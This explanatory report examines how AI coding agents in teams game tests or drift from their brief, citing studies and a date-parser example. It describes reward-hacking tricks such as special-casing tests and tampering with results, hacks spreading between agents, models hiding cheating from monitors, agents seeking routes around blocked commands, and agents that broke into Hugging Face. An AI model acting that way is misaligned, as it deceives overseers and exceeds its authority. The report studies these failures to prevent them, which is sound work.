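They also let agents opt out in the three settings that contained an impossible task. When they told agents to skip any article they couldn't summarise, gaming fell below 3 per cent for every model except xAI's Grok 4, where it fell to 7 per cent. The "bailout" command helped less in the programming settings. Across the three settings, the option to opt out strongly reduced gaming by OpenAI and xAI models, while the other models gamed about as much as before or slightly more.

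Training may explain why instructions reduce gaming less in programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which trained their reasoning by rewarding successful answers. Gaming increased in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The increase averaged 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others. An instruction in the prompt has to counteract any habit of gaming the model learned in that training. Models allowed to reason for longer gamed somewhat more on average.

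Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues warn that their prohibitions probably work better than a real team's would, because they knew each exploit in advance. A team that knows an exploit that well can often change the check to block it. For example, the sales software could reject a sale that belongs to someone else, and the scoring program could flag an answer about an empty file.

### Which words reduce gaming

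Newer studies found larger effects than METR did. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tasks, 37.1 per cent of successful runs involved cheating when the models had no instruction against it, compared with 14.7 per cent with a standard instruction and 5.9 per cent with a severe one. The models also solved more tasks with either instruction. In *Truthgate*, each of four one-sentence notices cut a Claude Sonnet model's cheating by 64 to 95 per cent without measurably reducing its honest passes. *CheatBench* (2026) tested "Don't cheat!" and a reminder to submit one's own work. Both could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating score was higher with the own-work reminder.

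So the claim that re-anchoring fails against gaming is too strong. But most of the instructions that worked well did more than repeat the goal. They stated whether to follow the specification or the test when the two conflicted, named forbidden acts, offered a way to stop, or attached a consequence to cheating. The date parser's brief included none of these, so showing it to the coder again would not add them.

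Even a bare "don't cheat" can clear up a model's real uncertainty about which solutions are allowed. METR points out that a model may treat an evaluation as a game in which finding unconventional solutions is part of the challenge, especially in cybersecurity, where tasks already call for hacking. *CheatBench* found a similar effect in chess, where agents cheated much less when the prompt asked them to demonstrate their chess ability with other players than when it asked them to beat the best chess programs.

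Restating the goal clarifies less in the date parser case, because in version A the visible tests agree with the brief. The coder special-cased them because this was easier than writing a parser. Gomez's results suggest that such gaming is less common than gaming a broken test, since the models almost never gamed nine other puzzles whose tests were sound. The evidence is mixed on whether instructions prevent it. They did little to stop o3 from gaming METR's task, but they worked much better on newer models in cybersecurity. A team could add a sentence against special-casing and let the coder report formats it can't handle, but the team would still need the held-out tests to know whether the coder had complied.

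These results also affect which repair to try first when it is unclear whether a team is gaming its metric. The earlier example used an invented 30 per cent chance that re-anchoring would cure gaming, which made hardening the better first choice only if gaming was more than 55 per cent likely. In Gomez's study, the short instruction reduced gaming by 28 per cent, close to the invented 30 per cent, while the written policy reduced it by 59 per cent. With a 60 per cent chance of a cure, the threshold for hardening first rises to 75 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because a drop in gaming across many new runs isn't the same as curing a team that is already gaming.

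### A lower rate with the same weak check

Relying on instructions is risky because the check remains as easy to game as before. In Gomez's study, the policy and channel together reduced gaming from 23.6 to 5.3 per cent. At that rate, about 53 of 1,000 similar runs would still be gamed, and people reading the scores could not tell which ones.

The improvement also makes the problem harder to notice. If someone carefully inspects ten runs, the chance of finding at least one gamed run is 1 − 0.764¹⁰, or about 93 per cent, at the original rate, and 1 − 0.947¹⁰, or about 42 per cent, at the lower rate. The inspection would then find nothing about 58 per cent of the time, and the team might conclude that its tests were now good enough.

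A model reading the logs would catch only some of the cheating that remains. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to monitor their agents' logs, the monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent on the bug-fixing tasks. In one case, an agent made its program behave as an incorrect test required, and the monitor accepted its explanation that this was for compatibility with older software.

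An instruction may stop working when the team changes models. The short instruction eliminated gaming by Claude Fable 5, but Gemini 3.5 Flash gamed twice as often with it as without it. A hidden test gives more lasting, though incomplete, protection because it doesn't depend on the coder's willingness to obey. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes agents that looked for another route when developers blocked one. For example, after the Qwen Team blocked certain commands that reached the software site GitHub, its agents tried others.

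Penalties during training may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as METR warns. An instruction in a prompt doesn't change the model this way, but people who judge the instruction only by how much cheating they still see could also miss hidden cheating.

### From one agent to a team

All of these experiments tested single agents, so applying their results to teams takes some guesswork. Summaries tend to drop side constraints such as an instruction against gaming, so the harness should insert that instruction and the exit into every agent's context, as it would the brief.

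When an agent uses the exit to report a broken test, the team should also pause the task until a person, or an agent that has the original brief, has examined the test. Otherwise, the orchestrator may keep giving the same task to new coders until one games the test. If each coder has a 9 per cent chance of doing so, as GPT-5 did with an exit, the chance that at least one of five coders games the test is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38 per cent. The orchestrator would accept that coder's work because it was the first to pass.

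Competing agents could also misuse a reporting channel. Gomez cites work by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate their competitors. An agent might invent the evidence in its report, so the reviewer should rerun the disputed test before changing it.

Repeating a rule may have even less effect in a team if the feedback contradicts it, as it did for the two agents that stopped checking each other's work and had no exit either.

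A real incident suggests the same. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gomez recounts that some of their tasks were impossible as set up, and that the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the faults. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of what the agents discussed on a channel they had improvised. In its review, OpenAI named "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four patterns behind the incident. Nobody has rerun the evaluation with such an exit, so it is unclear whether one would have stopped a large group of agents that were already sharing workarounds.

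## Tightening the checks on a team that has drifted

Restating the goal reduces gaming more than the argument for matching repairs predicts. Researchers have paid much less attention to the opposite mismatch, where the people in charge respond to drift with harder tests. In version B of the date parser, the coder follows instructions to read ambiguous dates month first. The people who commissioned the library see only that it fails 18 of the 40 later tests. They might suspect gaming and ask for stricter checks.

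### Tests written from the team's plan

The quickest way to get more tests is to ask the team's own tester, but it works from the latest summary. So if it writes 20 new tests and six contain ambiguous dates, all six will expect the wrong, month-first answer. The visible score rises from 50 of 50 to 70 of 70, while the library still fails the same 18 tests drawn from the brief. The wrong rule also looks more official, because an agent that reads the test suite will find six more tests enforcing it.

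Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often tests written from faulty code enforce the fault, meaning that they pass on the faulty code and fail on the correct code. They took 145 past changes to the open-source projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote tests for each faulty version without seeing the correct one. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 per cent of the tests enforced the fault, and only 2.4 to 4.8 per cent revealed it. The model could revise each test for up to six turns to make it pass on the faulty code. This is common practice in such tools, and it favours tests that agree with the fault.

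After several later changes to the projects, 83 to 91 per cent of the enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. When someone fixes the fault, such a test fails, and the developer has to work out whether the test or the fix is wrong. In version B, if an agent restored the rule on ambiguous dates, the library would fail the six new tests as well as the ones the tester had rewritten earlier, and an orchestrator that trusted the suite would send the correct library back.

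Charoosaei and colleagues studied faults in code, so applying their results to tests written from a drifted plan is an inference.

### Tests written from the original brief

Someone outside the team could write the new tests from the brief instead. In a 365-day year, 132 dates are ambiguous when written in numerals, because the day and the month are different numbers and both are 12 or lower. Five random dates would therefore include at least one ambiguous date about 89 per cent of the time. But a test with such a date exposes the drift only if the person who wrote it knows that the correct output is an error.

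Models can work out a test's expected answers from a written requirement, within limits. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) had five models do this for ten real bugs, and the models' answers matched the requirement more closely than the existing program. Ma wrote each requirement by comparing the buggy code with the corrected code, so it described exactly the behaviour the bug affected, which a real brief might not. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that basing expected answers on a specification improved fault detection, but people still had to check the tests.

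How much the coder learns from a failed test depends on the feedback:

| The coder receives | What it can infer |
|---|---|
| The score, 22 of 40 | Something is wrong |
| The failing input, 03/04/2025 | The library mishandles this date |
| The input and the expected error | The library should reject this date |
| The input, the expected error and the rule from the brief | The library should reject all ambiguous dates |

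Only the most detailed feedback includes the lost goal, and it quotes the brief to do so, which makes it re-anchoring by way of a test report. A coder given only the input and the expected error has to guess the rule. It might reject every date written in numerals, which would pass the tests on ambiguous dates but wrongly reject the other 233 dates in the year.

It might also guess correctly, since a capable model knows that people in London and New York read 03/04/2025 differently. *FeedbackEval* (2025), which compared kinds of feedback for code repair, gives some support for this. Models succeeded 57.9 per cent of the time with feedback from failed tests, nearly as often as with expert-style comments from another model (62.9 per cent) or mixed feedback (63.6 per cent). In those repairs, however, the coder's own instructions had not asked for the faulty behaviour.

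### When the instructions and the tests disagree

In Version B, the tester has already rewritten its own correct tests once to fit the month-first parser. Locking the new tests would prevent another rewrite, but the coder would have the same reason to think the tests were wrong. That suspicion isn't unreasonable, because defective tests often reject correct work.

In the closest experiment, *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 538 short Python programs, each with a bug. One instruction identified the real fault, and another confidently blamed the wrong part of the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 90 per cent of the programs with the right instruction and 60 per cent with the wrong one. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the figures were 96 and 85 per cent. When asked separately whether the wrong instructions were correct, the models mostly recognised that they weren't.

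Jaiswal and colleagues then continued with the programs that the wrong instruction had made worse. For up to five rounds, they gave the model the problem statement, its current code, a failing test and a new wrong instruction. Models were no more likely to disregard the wrong instructions in later rounds than in earlier ones, even though the failing tests kept contradicting those instructions. The researchers then removed the wrong instructions and let the models use the failing tests to repair the code, but most of the programs still hadn't recovered after five more rounds.

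The failure to recover is less striking than it sounds. The researchers compare it with an earlier trial that started from the original bugs, but the recovery trial included only problems on which the model had already failed repeatedly. The two trials therefore differed in more than their starting code, although the researchers say that was the only difference. Their published procedure also counts a program as unrecovered if it fails even one test, and the models used little or no extended reasoning.

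The models in this study also had the correct problem statement throughout, unlike the coder in version B. But they received a new wrong instruction in every round. A team would face the same pressure if its orchestrator had drifted too and kept repeating the month-first rule.

*Multi²* (2026) describes similar persistence in a simulated science task where an agent had to find a plant. Agents that had drifted often repeated commands the environment had already rejected. Explicit subgoals and further training together reduced the drift, but the examples don't show how much each contributed.

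### How drift could turn into gaming

A coder whose instructions contradict the tests can still get them to pass, even if it cannot edit them. If the feedback includes the failing inputs, the coder can hard-code an error for each of the 18 ambiguous dates and keep the month-first parser for everything else. The library would then pass all 40 tests, but if those 18 dates fall in the same year, it would still guess at the other 114 ambiguous dates in that year. The team would now be gaming the tests as well as drifting, and these tests could no longer detect either problem.

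*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides evidence for part of this sequence. The study gave agents puzzles from ImpossibleBench in which every correct program failed one test. The instructions forbade special-casing and allowed agents to stop and report the problem. When agents had no earlier submissions to read, none cheated in groups of seven, and 2 of 159 did in groups of 256. When agents could see that six honest teammates' programs had failed, 14 per cent cheated, although none of those programs showed them how.

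Telling agents that code will be accepted if it passes the visible tests may also encourage cheating. Of 68 single agents told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not told. Working alone rather than in a team may explain part of the difference. Allowing repeated attempts also raised cheating in the original ImpossibleBench study, and Gabor and colleagues found far more gaming on problems with ambiguous tests, though they had only nine such problems.

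Much like Vaid's agents, the coder in version B cannot satisfy both its instructions and the tests, and its honest work keeps failing. However, some of Vaid's results suggest that gaming is far from inevitable. In another experiment, agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat were less likely to copy it if they also saw a note acknowledging that the test was faulty. Copying fell from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 95 to 81 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, so an agent that thinks a test is broken may be less inclined to game it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

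In version B, a report that the new tests were broken would be mistaken but useful. If the coder wrote that the test expects an error but its instructions are to read the date month first, anyone with the original brief could see which rule had been lost. Before a team that may have drifted gets harder tests, it should therefore have a way to report tests it thinks are broken.

So far, the claim that hardening turns drift into gaming rests only on argument. In his single-author preprint, Vaid used one model for most of his experiments, and his agents had the right specification but the wrong test. Nobody has measured what happens when the test is right and the agents' goal is wrong.

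### A company that kept the wrong record

Agents can also ignore evidence that is much clearer than a failed test. In Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* (2026), Rohit Krishnan described a simulated company, Helios Field Services, where five agents ran operations, finance, customer support, engineering and risk. They shared a system of tickets, emails and billing records, but each saw and controlled different parts of it. They had to deal with an outage at an important customer, Clearwater Medical, while evidence about the cause arrived over several rounds.

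A decision to hold an approval had contributed to the outage. The finance agent recorded a problem with "release timing" but didn't mention that decision. The engineering agent read this and wrote about the sequence of the release, and the operations agent then changed the work order to "monitoring". By the sixth round, the company's official record no longer contained the cause. The billing system also showed that the customer's service-guarantee clock had stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to require a credit and a review.

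The decisive evidence had reached all five agents in about the fifth round, but they wrote five more reports without correcting the record. Krishnan says the result was the same with and without pressure from the company's leaders. He blames the way each agent reduced the cause to what mattered for its own role and passed that version to the next. The date rule disappeared in a similar way, and the Helios agents' response to the late evidence suggests that a correct test result might not restore it.

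Krishnan had trouble producing this effect. In his failed attempts, the agents stopped behaving like a divided company once every role could see the same durable memo. Showing them the raw evidence early, telling them to revise stale explanations, and including integrity in their role goals also helped them keep to the truth. Most of these changes resemble re-anchoring. But in another discarded scenario, the agents had official process controls and used them correctly, so checks may sometimes help too.

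This was an informal experiment. Strange Loop Canon does not name the models or give the number of runs, and Krishnan was looking for a scenario that produced drift. He did not compare the set-ups systematically, so his remarks on what removed the effect are useful suggestions for an experiment, not measurements. A single agent did not drift in the same scenario, but it presumably had all the information that the team had divided among five roles.

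### Detecting drift is not repairing it

Harder tests can still be useful to a drifted team. Checks drawn from the brief may be the best way to discover the drift, because they don't depend on what the agents remember and nobody has to read long logs to use them. One program that Zhao and colleagues examined passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Such a result shows that the work doesn't meet the specification, but not why.

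Nobody knows whether these checks are the best way to detect drift, because they have not been compared with reading the handover notes or asking agents to state their goal. The checks also miss constraints that leave no trace in the finished program, such as a rule to ask permission before deleting files.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* describes an extreme example of detection without repair. After the agent lost its store of commitments, the software kept comparing the agent's actions with the plan the complete system would have followed. The agent never saw the result, so the comparison could not bring it back to the plan. A held-out test has the same limitation if only the people watching the score see its result.

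To repair the drift, someone has to find out where the goal was lost. Li and colleagues describe a coding agent whose memory turned "do not delete outside auth" into "clean up irrelevant files". In another example, an agent asked only to inspect a live system's configuration ends up with permission to edit it. A test might reveal the damage in both cases, but the repair is to correct the memory in the first and the assignment in the second.

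*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) proposes tracing an agent's steps back to the last point where they fit the original goal, then listing the changes the agent has made since. The agent may have to correct some of these, or ask a person to do so, before it continues. For the date parser, this would lead back to the handover note that changed "reject" to "take care". The later changes would include the month-first parser, the rewritten tests and any new tests based on the drifted plan. After restoring the rule and correcting this work, the team could use the tests drawn from the brief to check whether the repair had succeeded.

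### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tightened the checks on a team after confirming that it had drifted. To run one, researchers could save the state of many teams that had lost a rule, confirm the loss by asking the agents to state the rule, and assign copies of each team at random to one of these conditions:

- no change
- more tests written from the team's plan
- tests written from the brief, with only the score as feedback
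- tests written from the brief, with the failing inputs and expected answers as feedback
- the original brief restated, with no new tests

The researchers would run a final set of tests, never used for feedback, to measure how often each group restored the lost rule. They would also read the code for special cases. If showing teams the failing inputs and expected answers restored the rule as often as restating the brief did, the case for matching the repair to the failure would be weaker. More special-casing in teams given the new tests than in unchanged teams would be direct evidence that the wrong repair can turn drift into gaming.

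An experiment would need about 90 independent teams per condition, spread over many tasks, to reliably distinguish a 50 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one. Half of the teams could have an exit that lets them report a test as "broken", to see whether these reports help people find the lost rule.

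## Failures in which gaming and drift occur together

A team can game its metric and drift from its brief at the same time, and either failure can cause the other. A coding agent that has lost track of a rule may start special-casing the tests that enforce it. An agent that has learned to cheat can also pass the habit on to teammates that would otherwise have worked honestly, much as the stock-trading agents picked up drift from a weaker agent's records. The teammates treat the cheat as an example or an assignment.

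In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured how cheating spreads among agents. They trained some agents to cheat, then put them in teams with agents that had not been trained to do so.

### How the first agent learns to cheat

Hu and colleagues trained four small models on difficult programming puzzles, with a reward that depended mainly on passing a test program with known weaknesses. A submission could pass without solving the puzzle, for example by stopping the tests early or altering the reported results. A stricter program without these weaknesses also tested each submission, but its results did not affect the reward. The researchers counted a submission as a confirmed hack if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the weak test and failed the strict one. They read 400 submissions with this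 label and found cheating in all of them.

In one set of runs, the prompt described the tricks and then added one of five messages, ranging from a request to cheat to a statement that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat. Prohibitions delayed cheating and modestly reduced it, but under all five messages, almost every submission that passed was a hack. The prohibition was in the prompt at every attempt, but training still rewarded each successful hack and so reinforced hacking.

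The prohibitions also made some models less open about cheating. The larger of two Qwen models acknowledged the trick in its written reasoning for 98 per cent of its hacks when the prompt asked for them, but for 0.7 per cent when the prompt forbade them. The smaller Qwen model could still identify the tricks as cheating when asked a factual question, but when asked about using one itself, it sometimes called the trick a safeguard against cheating. Google's Gemma model usually remained open about cheating. A team that diagnoses gaming by reading its agents' reasoning could therefore miss it in some models.

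In a second set of runs, the prompt never mentioned cheating. The models had instead been trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents that explained the tricks and described them as misaligned. All four models still learned to use the tricks once they were rewarded for passing the weak check. Hu and colleagues then used two of them, the larger Qwen model and Gemma, as the source agents and measured their influence on other agents.

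### Code, memory and plans

In the simplest test, a coder without this training saw several of a source agent's submissions for other puzzles, with a note that each had passed the automated grader. It then wrote a solution to a new puzzle. With ten examples from the Qwen source, 84.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were confirmed hacks, compared with 0.4 per cent of GPT-5.5's. With three examples, the rate for Opus 4.7 was already 51.5 per cent.

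Hu and colleagues also tried three other routes. In the shared-memory test, the coder could look up earlier submissions by both agents and their results. In the planning test, the source agent wrote plans in ordinary language for the coder to carry out, and revised them after failed attempts. In the feedback test, a coder that had seen the source's code and failed its first attempt could read the error report and try again, up to eight times. The results with the Qwen source, for five of the 14 models, were:

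| Coder | Examples of code | Shared memory | Plans | Feedback after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.0% | 19.4% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 11.1% | 2.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | Not tested | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.9% | 1.3% |

The first two columns show the share of submissions that were hacks. The last two show the share of puzzles on which the coder produced at least one hack, with several attempts allowed, and the feedback column includes only puzzles where the first attempt failed. The columns are therefore not directly comparable, but they show that a model can resist one route to hacking and still be vulnerable to another. GPT-5.5 almost never copied a hack at first, but it used one on about a quarter of the puzzles it had initially failed.

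Gaming can reach an agent as drift, as it did with Llama. Llama never copied the trick from code, perhaps because it didn't recognise what the code was for, but it often followed a plan that asked for the trick. About 72 per cent of the Qwen source's plans directed the coder to cheat, while an untrained planner led to almost no hacks. The team as a whole was gaming its tests, but the coder may have been following an assignment that had departed from the brief, although it could also read the original problem.

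The form of the trick also affected Opus 4.7's rate, which was only 18.6 per cent with ten examples from the Gemma source. Gemma's trick usually stood alone and had no obvious link to the puzzle, while Qwen's looked like reusable test software that any project might include.

Both source agents had learned to cheat under controlled conditions, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary teams contain such an agent. They also cover only Python puzzles and three tricks. The comparison with other source agents is convincing, however, because those that had only read the documents or only received the reward training caused hacks in at most 2.1 per cent of submissions.

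### When cheating spreads without its source

Hu and colleagues then removed the source agent after the first handover. In each chain, six coders used the same model, and each saw passing submissions from the coder before it. On the full set of puzzles, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. But on puzzles that a model solved no more than half the time when working alone, cheating persisted in several chains and grew in some of the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains.

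In these growing chains, later coders placed the trick inside otherwise normal code and added comments that defended it, and the comments became more common and more persuasive. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B cheated in 15.6 per cent of its submissions when given ten examples from Gemma, the original source, and in 87.1 per cent when given ten from the sixth coder. A team that audits only the agent that first cheated would miss the more influential version of the trick.

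Hu and colleagues explain growth and decline with a simple formula. Suppose a small fraction x of the passing submissions are hacks, and each new coder sees k of them. Its chance of seeing a hack is about kx. If it copies a single hacked example with probability θ, it produces a hack with probability of about kθx. Let u be the probability that it passes without a hack when none of its examples are hacked. Hacks will then make up about kθx/u of the passing submissions that it hands on, so the fraction changes at each handover by a spread factor of

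R = k × θ / u

With five examples and a 10 per cent chance of copying a hack (k = 5 and θ = 0.1), R is 0.56 for a coder that succeeds 90 per cent of the time (u = 0.9). If hacks start at 1 per cent of submissions, they fall to about 0.2 per cent after three handovers. For a coder that succeeds 30 per cent of the time (u = 0.3), R is 1.67, and the share of hacks rises to about 4.6 per cent over the same three handovers. Both coders have the same chance of copying a hack, but the second produces fewer honest solutions to dilute the hacks.

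The estimated factor for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard puzzles was 3.40 (95 per cent interval, 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked example came with a comment defending it, and below 1 without such a comment. This suggests that removing comments from shared code might slow the spread, although the hacked examples with and without comments may have differed in other ways.

A further experiment supports the idea that honest solutions curb cheating. Hu and colleagues mixed correct solutions into the pool from which each Gemini coder received its examples. The formula predicted that cheating would stop growing once correct solutions made up about 53 per cent of the candidate submissions. Cheating grew when they added none, persisted at 36 per cent, and declined at 53 and 69 per cent. At 69 per cent, hack sharing had stopped in all three chains by the third coder.

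The formula applies only while hacks are rare. Even if R is below 1, cheating can grow in a team where hacks are already common, because a coder that sees several hacked examples may be much more likely to copy them than one that sees a single example.

### Orchestrators that favour the cheating agent

An orchestrator that doesn't cheat can still give cheating more influence by assigning more work to an agent that does. Hu and colleagues had an orchestrator assign each puzzle to one of four coding agents based on their past submissions, pass records, size and cost. Several orchestrators chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same model in the same position. This also happened when they were given no information about size or cost and were told only to get as many tasks solved correctly as possible. If the team shares its code, each extra assignment to the cheating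 agent also gives the others more hacked examples.

Combining several agents' work did not reliably remove the hacks. In another test, an agent received one candidate from a source agent and three from honest coders, along with each candidate's result on the weak check, and wrote the team's final submission. When the source's candidate was the only one that passed, Opus 4.7 submitted a hack in 42.7 per cent of cases with the Gemma source, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 34.5 per cent with the Qwen source. Nine of the 14 models never submitted a hack with the Qwen source. When at least one honest candidate also passed, every model submitted hacks in less than 1 per cent of cases.

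Majority opinion gives a team little protection if its members judge success by the same weak check. The danger is greatest on tasks where no member has an honest solution that passes, because a hack is then the only solution that appears to succeed.

### Reviewing the code without fixing the check

Hu and colleagues tested two repairs on coders that received plans from the Qwen source. In the first, they prompted each coder to check, before submitting, whether its code solved the problem for any valid input or merely exploited the grader, and to rewrite it if necessary. This reduced cheating in every model they tested, but most models still produced some hacks.

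The second repair was a separate verifier that accepted or rejected each submission. Verifiers blocked most hacks, but most verifiers accepted more hacks when they also saw a message that all the tests had passed. A team should therefore hide the test results from its verifier, or at least ask for a verdict on the code before showing them.

Every verifier reduced the number of hacks the team delivered when it returned its reasons and let the planner and coder try again, and several reduced it to zero or nearly zero. But even these verifiers rejected some genuine solutions, and the game with missing work logs showed that reviewers can become less strict over a long collaboration.

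A verifier can stop cheating from spreading without catching every hack. If it accepts hacks with probability h and other passing submissions with probability g, the spread factor becomes R × h/g. With R measured at 3.40, the verifier must accept hacks less than 29 per cent as often as other passing submissions to stop the spread. If it accepts 80 per cent of the others, it can accept at most about 23 per cent of the hacks. This keeps a small amount of cheating from growing, but some hacks would still reach users.

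Neither repair changed the weak check. The strict program blocked all three tricks, so using it to award passes would have removed their advantage. But it used the same test inputs as the weak check, and some of the Qwen models' submissions passed it by special-casing those inputs. A team facing such agents would also need held-out tests. Hu and colleagues recommend combining review with stronger tests and treating code, memories and plans from other agents as untrusted.

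### Diagnosing the July 2026 incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had some of the same features, though it was not part of a designed experiment. The OpenAI agents under evaluation were supposed to work separately, but they improvised a message board to communicate. OpenAI investigated the causes, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour.

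Gaming explains much of what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a universal cheat for the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), most agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but some had read the evaluation's published code, which also checked whether an agent had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the extra work could not raise their scores. It was still gaming in the strict sense, because the agents did the work for the score they expected.

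*The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren’t just...*, a forum post, also argues that the agents' behavior was gaming. It notes that the evaluation's public prompts tightly restrict the target and the permitted methods, so the agents were probably violating their instructions to raise their apparent score. On this account, the agents had the rules and broke them, like the coder in version A of the date parser.

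But the agents' messages and reasoning also contain signs of drift. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting information and access that might help the group. One wrote that its task was originally something else but "we've diverged". Another recognised that its next step was unauthorised and paused. When a different agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part.

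In its technical report, OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, agents that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that caused them to "deviate from their goal". This suggests that stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat, then found one another, and then adopted goals that none of them had been given at the start.

There is strong evidence that difficult tasks contributed. Tasks that no model had solved before dominated the message board. By OpenAI's counts, each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that had been solved. Some of these tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible, but an agent that can't find an honest solution is in much the same position either way.

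Training probably contributed too. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that led to the main model involved, and that cheating sometimes earned a high reward. Hu and colleagues' source agents learned their tricks in a similar way. OpenAI's finding doesn't show how much training contributed to the incident, because nobody has compared the model with one that never received those rewards.

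Both investigations have limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the company's own timeline begins months earlier. OpenAI was also investigating its own models, with monitoring tools it had improved after learning what to look for. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since asked AI companies to examine the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. A team would need that information to choose between hardening and re-anchoring.

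### Which repairs would have reached the causes

Neither kind of repair would have reached every cause on its own:

| Cause | Hardening | Re-anchoring | A more direct repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that no model could solve | Leaves the agent stuck | Leaves the agent stuck | Correct or remove the task, or provide an exit |
| Rewards for cheating in training | Removes the reward, if the new check catches the cheat | Unlikely to be enough while cheating still pays | None |
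| Attempts to satisfy the scorer | Protects the score but may not stop the attempts | Might help if it states which methods are allowed | An exit that counts as an acceptable result |
| Goals taken from other agents | Has little direct effect | Reminds agents who may change their task | Block or label messages from other agents |

These judgements are inferences from the published accounts. The scorer is the most surprising case because the agents believed its check was stricter than it was, which kept some of them working after they had the right answer. Hardening the real scorer would have made the scores more trustworthy, but it might also have led the agents to try harder to deceive it. A stricter check is safer when an agent that cannot pass has another acceptable way to finish.

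A later test at OpenAI suggests that the agents' instructions and software mattered a great deal. The company built an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task. The harness and system prompt from OpenAI's commercial products could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100, compared with the simpler prompts the company uses to evaluate research models. The commercial prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds, so it is closer to re-anchoring than to hardening.

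This seems to conflict with the training runs in which prohibitions did not prevent cheating. One likely reason is that those models were still being rewarded for breaking the rule, while a model whose training is over is not. But OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show what the prompt would have achieved alone. OpenAI also calls the experiments preliminary. The new evaluation can't show whether the prompt would still have worked once hundreds of agents were exchanging messages.

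Researchers could diagnose the cause more clearly by rerunning the evaluation in a secure environment under four conditions, with or without the unsolved tasks and with or without messages from other agents. If removing the unsolved tasks stopped most of the misconduct even when agents could communicate, the main cause would be that agents had no honest way to proceed. If isolated agents still cheated but stayed on their own tasks, that would support treating the shared goals as drift that spread through the messages.

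OpenAI plans to address all these causes at once. It is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their original task over long periods. Combining hardening, exits and re-anchoring makes sense after a serious incident, but if misconduct falls, it will be hard to tell which change caused the drop.

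### The order of repairs

When a team is both gaming and drifting, the order of repairs matters because one repair can undo or distort another. Suppose the date parser team's coder has special-cased the visible tests, and its instructions have drifted to say that ambiguous dates should be read month first. Stricter tests written from the current plan would enforce the month-first rule. If the coder were only reminded of the original goal, it could still pass by adding more special cases.

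The team should first stop new work from spreading and recover the original brief. If agents share code or memory, they should temporarily stop copying from it. Someone should also check whether the task can be done and whether the tests agree with the brief. If an agent has no honest way to pass, the team should correct the task or give the agent a way to exit it before doing anything else.

Next, before cleaning up the shared code, the team should harden the check with tests that are drawn from the recovered brief and hidden from the coder. Otherwise, new hacks will keep arriving. With a spread factor of 1.67, a clean-up that left even a few hacks would help only briefly, because they would multiply again. A verifier that accepts hacks a quarter as often as other submissions would reduce the factor to about 0.42, and the remaining hacks would then tend to disappear.

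The team still needs to clean up, because a factor below 1 guarantees a decline only when hacks are rare. It can run its old submissions through the new tests and remove those that fail, along with the plans and notes that recommended the trick. It should also recalculate the pass records that the orchestrator uses to choose coders, or the cheating agent will keep its advantage.

The orchestrator can then restate the brief, preferably to agents with fresh contexts, and have them correct the existing work. For the date parser, they would replace both the special cases and the month-first rule. The orchestrator would then check the result with a final set of held-out tests. If the agents fail these tests but can state the brief correctly and have no special cases in their code, they may be unable to do the task, in which case neither repair will help much.

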